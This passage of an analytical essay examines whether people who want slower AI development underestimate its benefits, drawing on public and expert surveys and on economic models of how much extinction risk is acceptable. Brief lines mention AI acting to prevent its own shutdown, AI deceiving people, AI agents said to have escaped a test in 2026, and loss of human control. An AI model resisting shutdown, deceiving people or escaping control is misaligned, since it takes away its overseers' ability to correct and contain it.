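| Net judgment | Not necessarily; the rating isn't a pure estimate | The inverse relation disappears when the question tells people to leave risks out of the benefit |
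| Word meaning | Not necessarily; the rating expresses approval | It disappears when the question replaces "risky" and "beneficial" with deaths and cures |
| Sound inference | No, if the reasoning and the risk estimate are right | People can give the reason that links the two, and the relation weakens when they have to hurry |
| Trust | Only if they trust or distrust the wrong people | Changing who makes a claim about AI changes both ratings, even if people feel the same about AI |
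| Ease of recall | Yes, if the remembered examples are unrepresentative | Asking people for more examples of harm lowers the benefit they expect, even if they feel the same about AI |

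## Whether people who want slower AI misjudge its benefits

Ben, the imaginary respondent who put AI's benefit at 3 when it was really 8, would stop wanting a slowdown if someone corrected him. Ann already put it at 8, so she would still want one. To find out whether more of the cautious majority are like Ben or like Ann, a researcher would need to know how much good cautious people expect from AI and how much it will really do. Surveys partly show what people expect, but nobody yet knows how much good AI will do, so researchers often compare the public's expectations with those of AI experts.

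### How Germans and AI researchers rate the same scenarios

The most detailed comparison comes from Germany, where Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 adults who roughly matched the national population for *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, the same team put the same statements to 119 academic AI experts. Each participant saw 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years, such as "improves our health" or "is misused by criminals". They rated each one on six-point scales for how likely it was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they would find it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

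| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | +12.7 | +25.2 |
| Average risk | +34.7 | +19.3 |
| Average usefulness | −5.2 | +15.3 |
| Average overall verdict | −19.7 | −4.0 |
| Correlation of risk with usefulness, across people | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Correlation of risk with usefulness, across the 71 statements | −0.52 | −0.53 |

The public saw AI as more dangerous and less useful than the experts did, and the Germans who thought it most dangerous also thought it least useful. Brauner and colleagues describe this as a cognitive bias that leads people to play down the benefits of a technology they find risky. If they are right, many Germans underestimate AI's benefits because they find it risky.

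However, many of the 71 statements describe something bad, as Brauner and colleagues acknowledge. The public gave criminal misuse the highest risk score on the list, +68, and a usefulness score of −27, which does not suggest bias. The experts rated the same list, which may be why the correlation across statements is almost identical in the two groups.

The researchers also warn that their choice of statements could have created a correlation, as banning one of the four inventions did in the earlier example. Someone listing important things AI might do would probably leave out those that are useless and safe, because they aren't interesting. In the example, leaving out the useless and safe invention lowers the correlation from 0 to −0.5.

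These problems matter much less for the −0.64 figure, which compares people rather than statements. A participant who happened to get mostly grim statements would look pessimistic about both risk and usefulness, but each participant got 15 statements, so most of this luck averages out. Some people do seem to take a darker view of AI in general.

The correlation doesn't show that people who want slower AI misjudge its benefits. It would still be −0.64 if everyone in the German sample had given usefulness ratings 20 points higher, or if the pessimists were right and the optimists had been misled by advertising. The weaker correlation among experts doesn't show that they are more accurate either, since a group of experts who all expected far too much from AI could produce it.

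The survey also encouraged quick answers. The typical member of the public finished in 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings, even if the questions about age, education and personality took no time. Brauner and colleagues say that their method captures quick reactions rather than careful assessments. A supporter of the affect view could reasonably reply that most people answer AI polls in much the same way.

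### Good outcomes that people call useless

The ratings of individual statements are better evidence of distortion than the correlation. The table shows three good outcomes and three bad ones.

| "In 10 years, AI ..." | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, experts | Usefulness, public | Usefulness, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | +20 | +69 | +31 | +61 |
| increases the wealth of many people | −18 | +24 | +4 | +50 |
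| creates many jobs | −31 | +16 | +2 | +60 |
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +91 | −27 | −62 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 | −24 | −33 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | −29 | −76 |

If AI made many people wealthier, that would be useful almost by definition, yet the public rated its usefulness barely above neutral and gave it a risk score of +25. Perhaps people disliked AI so much that they gave even a benefit a low rating. They may also have rated it lower because they doubted it would happen or thought about who would lose out.

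Some participants probably avoided the ends of the scale, as people tend to do when they are unsure what a question means or are answering quickly. The public rated the destruction of humanity as much less useless than the experts did, which is hard to explain by dislike of AI. But staying near the middle can't explain the whole gap between the two groups. It could pull the experts' average usefulness rating of +15 towards 0 but not below it, and the public's average was −5. The rest of the gap may come from dislike, disbelief or knowing less about AI.

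The public can also see a development as both risky and useful. It gave self-driving cars +36 for risk and +22 for usefulness, and AI that learns faster than humans +35 and +22. A person relying entirely on one good or bad feeling would rate each development as either risky or useful, but not both.

### How much weight people give to risk

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much each rating contributed to a person's overall verdict. For the public, the formula that fitted best was:

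verdict = −3.6 + (0.70 × usefulness) − (0.36 × risk)

Usefulness therefore counted 1.95 times as much as risk. Among the experts it counted 3.19 times as much, mainly because risk mattered less to them. On this evidence, the average German is very different from Ann, who cares three times as much about risk as about benefit.

These weights may be misleading, because people may have already subtracted the risks when they rated AI's usefulness. Suppose a woman cares equally about benefit and risk but answers the usefulness question this way. Her usefulness rating will then match her overall verdict, and the researchers' method would assign risk a weight of zero, though she counted it in full. If many Germans answered like her, the public cares more about risk than the formula suggests.

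The contrast between the groups is also uncertain. The study had only 119 experts, so their true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 71 statements instead of for each person, usefulness counted 1.4 times as much as risk for the public and 1.6 times as much for the experts, and risk mattered about equally to both groups.

A bigger limitation is that Brauner and colleagues didn't ask whether AI should slow down. Their survey can show that some people think AI isn't very useful, but not that the same people would choose caution in a trade-off question.

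### Cautious people who accept the benefits

An American survey did ask about both. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a poll of 2,000 adults that the research firm Bryson Gillette conducted in September and October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning systems that "can independently pursue complex goals and perform as well as skilled human experts", including in scientific research and medical treatment. Respondents also read that supporters expected many benefits and critics warned of significant risks.

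Respondents then rated possible benefits as reasons to develop the technology, and possible risks as reasons not to. Some 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it, and 8% called it a bad one. For accelerating economic growth, 70% called it a good reason. Among the risks, 64% said the danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop it, and 61% said the same of mass unemployment.

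Most of them still wanted expert-level AI to be delayed or never developed. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 40% thought developers should wait until it was proven controllable and safe. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

At least 39% of adults must have both called curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI and opposed building it under current conditions. That is about 70% of the cautious group, and the true figure is probably higher. So most cautious Americans do not dismiss the idea of AI curing diseases.

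Saying that cures are a good reason to develop AI is different from expecting AI to deliver them. Someone who thinks AI will never cure anything could still say that curing diseases would be an excellent reason to build it. The answer shows that the person values cures, which few people would deny, but not how many cures they expect or how soon.

The policy question also had an easy answer, since waiting until AI is safe sounds sensible and the option, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, didn't mention how long the wait might be or what people would lose in the meantime. The institute, which sponsored the poll, also had a clear interest in the result, as it released the poll alongside a call to prohibit superintelligence. That is a reason to be wary of the 56%, but less so of the 83%, which doesn't support the case against building such systems.

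### What happens when people know more

Bryson Gillette also tested what respondents knew about AI by asking which of 16 things it could already do. It put those who got at least 12 right in a high-knowledge group (24% of the sample) and those who got seven or fewer right in a low-knowledge group (15%).

| | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
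| Economic growth is a good reason | 70% | 72% | 63% |
| Systems pursuing goals in harmful ways is a good reason not to | 72% | 62% | 56% |
| Mass unemployment is a good reason not to | 67% | 61% | 53% |

Here, better-informed people saw both more benefit and more risk in AI. If ignorance made people dismiss AI's benefits and exaggerate its dangers, better-informed people should have seen more benefit and less risk. This suggests that teaching the public about AI might correct some low benefit estimates without making people want faster AI development.

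There are a few reasons to be careful with this result. The test included whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, so high scorers had to know some alarming facts. Low scorers may have been less interested in the topic and less inclined to call anything a good reason. High scorers were also older, richer and better educated. And the pattern was weaker for "superhuman AI", which Bryson Gillette described as far exceeding the best humans. Among both high and low scorers, 55% called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop it. Possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop it for 79% of high scorers and 48% of low scorers.

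Bryson Gillette reports that 71% of high scorers wanted to ban or delay expert-level AI, compared with 58% of moderate and 45% of low scorers. The 71% is probably a misprint, because the shares given for high scorers add up to 109%, and the total for the whole sample is consistent only with a figure of about 61% or 62%. With that correction, high scorers were still the most cautious group, but by a smaller margin.

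People who claimed to know a lot answered differently from people who did well on the test. Unrestricted development was supported by 46% of those who described their knowledge as advanced or expert and by 39% of low scorers. Brauner and colleagues asked people to rate how well they could understand and use AI, and found that those who rated themselves highly saw AI as more useful (a correlation of 0.27) and less risky (−0.18). Self-confidence and enthusiasm may go together without either being evidence of accurate knowledge.

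### One opinion of AI, or several

A person who judges AI by a single feeling should give similar answers about everything it might affect. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, gives some evidence that people don't judge AI this way. In February and March 2026, the center asked 1,330 adults what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Only 17% expected a positive impact, 42% expected a negative one, and 32% thought it would be equally positive and negative. But their answers about seven particular areas varied greatly from one area to another.

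| Impact of AI on ... | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Government effectiveness and efficiency | 24% | 31% |
| The overall economy | 19% | 38% |
| Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% |
| Relations between the United States and China | 5% | 43% |

At least 40% of adults expected AI to help medical research but didn't expect it to be good for the country overall. Although 42% expected a negative impact overall, at most 16% of adults expected both that and harm to medical research. So at least 26% of adults, or about six in ten of the pessimists, expected a negative impact overall but did not expect AI to harm medical research.

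Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to expect AI to have a positive impact on the country (23% and 12%) and on the economy (27% and 13%). But the two groups were about equally likely to expect a positive impact on medical research (59% and 56%). Whatever made Democrats more pessimistic about AI did little to lower their hopes for medicine, although more of them expected harm there (19%, compared with 11% of Republicans).

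The survey suggests that people can dislike AI and still form separate opinions about what it can do. It doesn't show that they expect enough from AI in medicine, since "somewhat positive" could mean a slightly better scanner or a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. This included 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact and 43% of those who expected a very positive one. Only 84 people were in the very positive group, so its figure could easily be off by ten points. Combining the groups gives a more reliable result, which is that people who expected a negative impact made up only about half of those who wanted more regulation. The other half expected AI to do at least as much good as harm, or weren't sure.

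People answering a question about AI's overall impact still have to combine the good with the bad. Pollsters can avoid this by asking about the two separately, as Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did in a March survey of 1,397 adults. It found that 35% were very or somewhat excited about AI and 80% were very or somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both, or more than two in five of those who were excited. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very excited (12%, compared with 3% of those who knew hardly anything) and the most likely to be very concerned (50%, compared with 31%). However, a person could think AI very useful without being excited about it, so the excitement question doesn't directly measure how beneficial people think AI is.

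### Medicine as a test case

Medicine is the benefit of AI that Americans most readily accept, so it is a good place to look for distorted judgments. Opinion appears to have worsened sharply between two Quinnipiac University polls, but the polls asked about different things. In April 2025, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 59% thought AI would do more good than harm in "medical advances", and 24% thought the opposite. In March 2026, the pollster asked about "health care", and 43% expected more good than harm, while 45% expected more harm.

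But "medical advances" suggests new drugs, while "health care" also brings to mind insurance companies and rushed appointments. In the 2025 poll, 71% said they wouldn't be comfortable with AI screening health insurance claims. Annenberg's figure for medical research was 57% in the same weeks as the second Quinnipiac poll, close to the 59% from a year earlier, so Americans may not have become less hopeful about discoveries.

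In January 2026, SSRS (2026) surveyed 1,007 adults for a medical center at Ohio State University and found that 55% believed AI could make some health processes more efficient, down from 64% when the same question was asked in 2024. The share who were open to AI in their own care fell from 52% to 42%. AI became more capable over those two years, so it is surprising that fewer people thought it could improve efficiency at all. Perhaps people tried AI tools and found them disappointing. But the affect heuristic also predicts such a decline when people come to like a technology less, and this is the clearest sign in these American polls that dislike may have lowered estimates of AI's benefits.

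Quinnipiac's 2026 poll also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% wanted to rely on AI alone, 14% on a human alone and 81% on both. Quinnipiac computer scientist Brian O'Neill took this as a sign of distrust. But someone can accept that AI is more accurate and still expect a doctor to catch some of its mistakes, and respondents weren't told that involving a human would make the result worse. Only the 14% clearly turned down the benefit. They may want a human to decide, or they may not have believed that the tool was more accurate.

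### Measuring against the experts

None of this shows whether people's estimates of AI's benefits are right. The German experts provide one possible benchmark. They were much more confident than the public that AI would improve health, carry out medical diagnoses and raise living standards within ten years.

The formula for the public's verdicts predicts what they would be if the experts were right and the public came to agree with them. The public's own average ratings give a verdict of −19.7. Substituting the experts' average usefulness rating of +15.3 raises it to about −5, and substituting their risk rating as well raises it to about 0, slightly above the experts' own verdict of −4. The public therefore seems to be more negative than the experts mainly because it expects less from AI, not because it cares more about risk. This supports the affect view, or at least the claim that mistaken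 estimates could matter. However, the formula describes differences between people at one moment, so it might not accurately predict how much someone's verdict would change if they changed their mind about AI's usefulness.

The experts are also a rather weak benchmark. The researchers emailed about 450 people, found mainly through their own contacts and lists of authors and conference speakers, and received 119 usable responses, 77 of them from Germany. More than half of the respondents described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed, rather than as experts. Each person rated only 15 statements, so about 25 people rated each one. The respondents had also chosen to work on AI, and liking it could make their estimates too high.

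Experts disagree with one another, too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts who fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The camps can't both be right, and their disagreement matters for estimating AI's benefits as well as its risks, since a catastrophe could come before benefits such as medical cures. Many of these experts also didn't know the arguments about danger very well. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off.

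People who know how AI works also can't necessarily predict what it will do for society. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* cites research in which experts forecast only slightly better than laypeople. How many lives AI saves will depend on hospitals, regulators and prices, and an AI researcher may know little more about these than anyone else.

In at least one case, the German experts look less accurate than the public. They gave AI writing scientific articles independently a likelihood score of +19, compared with the public's +44, and AI systems can now produce whole research papers with little human help. The experts also thought it unlikely that humans would lose control of AI (−24), while the public thought it fairly likely (+18). OpenAI agents escaped a test in the summer of 2026, and although humans didn't permanently lose control of AI, the incident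 fits the public's answer better. These examples concern AI's abilities and dangers, and it will take years to find out whether the experts have overestimated its benefits.

Even if the experts are exactly right, the public's average error is modest. The two groups' usefulness ratings differ by about 20 points on a 200-point scale, or about one point out of ten. A short message about danger lowered benefit ratings by roughly the same amount in the replication by Efendic and colleagues. The gap is larger for some good outcomes, at about one and a half points out of ten for better health and nearly three for new jobs. Ben's error was five points. Some Germans are surely as far off as he was, but the typical member of the public is much closer to the experts. Correcting so small an error would change the minds of only those who were nearly undecided.

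## Whether the choices respond to the size of the benefit and the risk

If the typical person's estimate of AI's benefits is only about one point out of ten too low, correcting it should change few minds, even among people who choose carefully. A better test of people in the cautious majority is whether their choices change when the numbers change a lot, as Ann's would.

To use this test, we need to know how much a careful person's choice should change, and that depends on whether the benefit or the risk changes. A person with fairly ordinary values could make the same choice whether AI will make everyone ten or a hundred times richer, yet change their mind on learning that the risk of catastrophe is 5% instead of 1%.

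### How much risk extra wealth is worth

Jones (2023), a Stanford economist, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how great a risk of human extinction a society should run for faster economic growth. Jones starts by putting lives and money into the same units. A typical American figure for the value of a 40-year-old's life is about $10 million. Someone that age might live another 40 years, so each year is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes around $40,000 worth of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

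Jones then imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year that people use it. He chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he says he made up the 1%. A year of use adds 10% to consumption. It also carries a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption, an expected loss of 6% of consumption, so the first year is worth the risk.

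As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the loss from the risk then equals the gain from growth. How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a single number, here called *g*. Doubling a person's consumption cuts the value to them of one more dollar to a half when *g* is 1, a quarter when *g* is 2, and an eighth when *g* is 3.

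| *g* | Years of using the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

People with a *g* of 1 should accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction, and people with a *g* of 3 should accept about 1 in 50, although they agree on what AI will do. They differ in their values, as Ann and Ben do in their weights.

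The result is also very sensitive to the risk estimate. If the AI had a 2% chance of killing everyone each year, the first year's risk would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and the benefit would be only 10%, so nobody in the table should start using it. Someone with a *g* of 1 should want forty years of AI if they think the yearly risk is 1%, but none if they think it is 2%.

### A gamble with no second chance

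A simpler case shows where these results come from. Suppose the value of a year of life, which economists call its utility, is:

utility = 6 + (*c*^(1−*g*) − 1) / (1 − *g*), or 6 + ln *c* when *g* = 1

Here *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, and death has a utility of 0. At today's consumption (*c* = 1), utility is 6 and a little extra consumption raises it by the same amount whatever *g* is, so a year of life is again worth six years of consumption.

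Suppose AI would immediately multiply everyone's consumption by ten, and people must either accept it now or do without it for good. When *g* is 2, a year of life with AI has a utility of 6 + (0.1 − 1) / (−1) = 6.9. Accepting is the better bet if the chance of survival times 6.9 is more than 6, so the risk must be below 1 − 6/6.9, or 13%. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for this case and for a smaller and a larger gain.

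| *g* | AI doubles consumption | AI multiplies it by ten | AI multiplies it without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 27.7% | Anything short of certain death |
| 2 | 7.7% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.6% | 7.7% |

When *g* is 3, going from a tenfold gain to unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Under the formula, such a person's utility can never exceed 6.5, however rich they become, and a tenfold gain already brings it to 6.495. Jones finds the same thing in a more detailed model. When *g* is 1, the formula implies that any risk short of certain death is worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that many economists use values above 1.

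People who already have enough to live on, and who care much more about staying alive than about getting richer, should give nearly the same answers when a pollster raises the economic benefits. So the cautious majority could stay the same size without anyone being irrational, though most of its critics would take this as a sign that people aren't weighing anything up.

### When people can wait

Pollsters usually ask people whether to go more slowly with AI, and rarely ask them to choose between AI now and no AI ever. Going more slowly is much easier to accept.

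Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live, and a ten-year delay would remove the risk completely. When *g* is 2, each person loses the extra 0.9 a year that AI would add during the delay, or 9 units in total. Going ahead now puts 40 years worth 6.9 each at risk, or 276 units. Waiting is therefore better once the risk is above 9/276, or about 3%.

A delay might only reduce the risk, so the last column shows what happens if ten years of safety work cuts it in half.

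| *g* | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Delay is better above this risk, if it removes the risk | Delay is better above this risk, if it halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 7% | 11% |
| 2 | 13% | 3% | 5% |
| 3 | 8% | 2% | 3% |

A person who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe should accept AI in every row if the choice is now or never. If a delay would remove the risk, the same person should prefer to wait when *g* is 2 or 3. Their answer to a pollster could therefore reverse depending on which alternative they had in mind, and the polls mostly don't specify one.

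If the risk would be just as high in ten years, the delay only postpones the benefits. Someone who expects China to build the same system in the meantime, with less care, might reasonably think that an American delay would make things worse.

Jones leaves delay out of his calculations and says it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code that searched for the best pause. In the corrected version, pausing is worthwhile for some settings.

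### Longer lives and later generations

These thresholds count only extra consumption for people alive today. The two largest omissions push in opposite directions.

AI might help people live longer, which makes more risk acceptable. A second and third car add little to a good life, but Jones's model values an extra year of life in full, however many years a person has already had. He supposes that AI brings 10% growth and a one-off risk of extinction, and then adds a halving of the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% when *g* is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when *g* is 3. (The starting figures are lower than in the simpler case partly because Jones lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, so people who refuse it still get richer.)

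The simpler case gives similar results. If AI also doubled people's remaining years, the now-or-never thresholds would rise to 64%, 57% and 54%. Even a delay that removed the risk completely would be better only if the risk exceeded 16%, 14% and 13%, respectively.

Medical benefits should therefore sway a careful person most. Someone told that AI will make the country ten times richer should accept little extra risk, but someone convinced that it will double their lifespan should accept much more. Americans are most hopeful about AI in medical research, but hoping that AI will help with research is much weaker than expecting to live to 200.

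Concern for later generations lowers the acceptable risk, mainly because a delay then uses up a smaller share of the life at stake. If 1,000 years of human life are at stake instead of 40, a ten-year delay uses up only 1% of them. A delay that removes the risk would then be better if the risk is above about 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.1%. The now-or-never thresholds don't change in the simple case, since later generations would gain from AI and lose from a catastrophe in the same proportion as people alive now.

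In Jones's fuller model, giving more weight to the future lowers those thresholds too, because ordinary growth would eventually make our descendants rich anyway. For an AI that brings infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when *g* is 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% when *g* is 3. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. That figure assumes the population keeps growing faster because fewer people die. In another of Jones's examples, where the number of births is fixed, the acceptable risk for doubling lifespans is 50%.

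In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that people who care only about their own survival should gamble even more, which worries him.

Jones also points out that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same 10% chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse, and he accepts that this would lower the acceptable risk. As Slovic argues, their dread would be part of how much they care about the danger, so they need not be exaggerating it.

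### The case for hurrying

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would let them live about 1,400 years by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If risk is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises their life expectancy when (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

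Average life expectancy is misleading at such high risks. With a 97% risk, everyone almost certainly dies at once, and the average stays high only because of a 3% chance of living for more than a thousand years. Bostrom grants that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and he adjusts his later models for this. Even with that adjustment, he thinks high risks are often worth accepting.

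He also works out how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. In his model, people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year from other causes, so waiting a year is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by about as much. Suppose the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by about two percentage points, which roughly matches the 2% chance that someone dies of another cause that year and AI would have gone well (2.5% × 80%). Each later year lowers the risk by less, so it is worth waiting only briefly. The table shows the best delay for some of the cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

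| Research cuts the risk each year by | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

People who care less about the distant future should wait longer. If they discount each later year by 3%, the eight-month delay becomes 2.6 years, and they should never launch a system with a 50% risk that nobody can reduce.

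Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do harm, for example by driving the work into military programmes, and says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, so his objection rests partly on self-interest, as does Bostrom's argument for speed.

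Many Americans who choose caution in polls could agree with Bostrom. He favours delays of months or years in many of his cases, and the poll questions give no length for the delay. A Gallup respondent who wants to keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly hasn't said whether they would accept one year of delay or thirty.

Bostrom's argument implies that older people should want superintelligence sooner if they care only about themselves, because they have less time to wait. In the Axios Harris poll, however, they were the age group most willing to wait. The Fox poll that set caution against the race with China leaned the other way, but it didn't mention medicine. Bostrom offers several reasons why people's stated preferences may not match their own interests, including love for their grandchildren and different beliefs about how dangerous AI is. Older people may also never have considered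 that AI could lengthen their lives. So the Harris result is stronger evidence against narrow self-interest than against coherent preferences.

### The chance of catastrophe people have in mind

In the simple case with no gain in lifespan, the choice between speed and delay depends on whether a person puts the risk of catastrophe above or below a threshold somewhere between roughly 2% and 11%. Polls about AI tend to ask questions that are far too coarse to show which side of that threshold a person is on.

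YouGov's question about whether everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence doesn't measure how likely people think that outcome is. The half who disagreed may have thought the chance was zero, or they may have thought it was 10%, which would be enough to justify a delay for nearly anyone in the tables. The German survey's likelihood score for AI destroying humanity doesn't translate into a percentage either.

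Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked people to rate how likely various outcomes were within ten years on a scale from 1 to 10. People rated catastrophic outcomes as much less likely than either AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. But they could still think catastrophe has a 5%, 10% or higher chance while rating it much less likely than a near-certain rise in misinformation, so these ratings alone are not a clear reason to go ahead.

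For comparison, Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to something like human extinction. Anyone who adopted that figure could coherently choose either way. They should accept AI if the alternative were never to have it, but wait if ten years of work would remove the risk and their *g* was 2 or 3. If they expected AI to double their lifespan, they should go ahead without waiting.

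This leaves plenty of room for the affect heuristic. Few people have any basis for deciding whether the chance of something unprecedented is 1% or 5%, so dread could easily lead them to the higher figure. Enthusiasm could just as easily lead them to the lower one, and so to favor speed over caution. At these low probabilities, an error too small to notice on a ten-point scale would be enough to change what a careful person should choose.

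### What happens when people read about AI

The experiments that changed judgments about nuclear power used messages about one side only. Several researchers have since done something similar with AI.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. They showed one group five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw headlines about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a fourth saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

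Reading five headlines about existential threats made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their ratings were 0.28 points higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

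The experiments also show whether fear of one danger spreads to others. If people judged AI by a single feeling, reading about extinction should have made them more worried about bias and job losses too. In the first experiment, it raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the third, the rise was 0.12 points and was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The results for likelihood and impact were similarly mixed. Any spillover was probably small, and it could occur even if people did not judge AI by a single feeling, since an AI that can destroy humanity can presumably spread misinformation.

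The affect heuristic predicts that people who read about AI's benefits will judge it less dangerous, as people did when they read that nuclear power was useful. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included groups who read about benefits, but their aim was to find out whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. Their article charts the average ratings of all four groups in the third experiment, including the one that read about benefits, but reports statistical tests only for the extinction headlines. The second experiment also measured people's feelings about AI and their support for AI policies, but the article doesn't report how the headlines affected either. It therefore reports no test of whether good news about AI lowers judged risk or support for regulation.

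A longer text seems to have more effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" or "makes decisions", changes how people see it. Between January and May 2026, Americans read packets of seven or eight pages. The four main packets were neutral about AI. Two covered large language models and two covered recommendation systems, which suggest what people might buy or watch. The two on each topic differed only in whether they used human terms. As a check that reading could change opinions at all, another 97 people read excerpts from articles about AI's catastrophic risks and major harms to society. Everyone answered questions before and after reading, such as whether people might lose control of AI and whether its effect on society was mostly good or bad.

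Using human terms made little or no difference to people's opinions, but the warnings changed them substantially. This is some evidence that it takes more than a few suggestive words to make people fear AI. Readers responded when given reasons to worry, but those reasons came in alarming language, and a packet that compares AI with nuclear weapons probably changes both feelings and beliefs.

Hou and colleagues didn't give anyone a packet about AI's benefits or ask whether AI should slow down. To answer their question about AI's overall effect on society, people had to weigh its benefits against its risks. If those who read the warnings became more negative, they may have seen a larger risk without changing their view of the benefits.

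Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people to find out what would mobilise the public. They argue that concern about AI rises when messages focus on lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, while talk of extinction hasn't led to sustained action. They suggest several reasons, including people's reluctance to think about death and the difficulty of connecting extinction with their own lives.

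A person who thinks unemployment very likely and extinction very unlikely could reasonably worry more about unemployment, even though extinction would also end everyone's job. Greater worry about unemployment therefore doesn't necessarily show a failure to respond to the size of the danger. It also suggests that some of the cautious majority aren't thinking about catastrophe at all, in which case Jones's thresholds have little to do with their choice.

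### Telling large stakes from small ones

Psychologists have often found that people respond weakly to the scale of a problem. Yudkowsky's chapter on biases describes the best-known example, in which researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. People seem to picture one bird covered in oil and choose an amount based on how they feel about it.

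Something similar may happen with AI. Hoes and Gilardi asked people how significant each outcome would be if it occurred. People rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms and benefits, even though a catastrophe that threatened human survival would be vastly worse than biased software by almost any measure.

The scale may partly explain this. People who give widespread job losses a 9 can rate the end of the world only one point higher. Some may also have doubted that the catastrophe would be as complete as the researchers meant. Still, inferring the public's preferences by multiplying these ratings of likelihood and impact would lead to the conclusion that the benefits of AI far outweigh the risk of catastrophe, which probably misrepresents what people care about.

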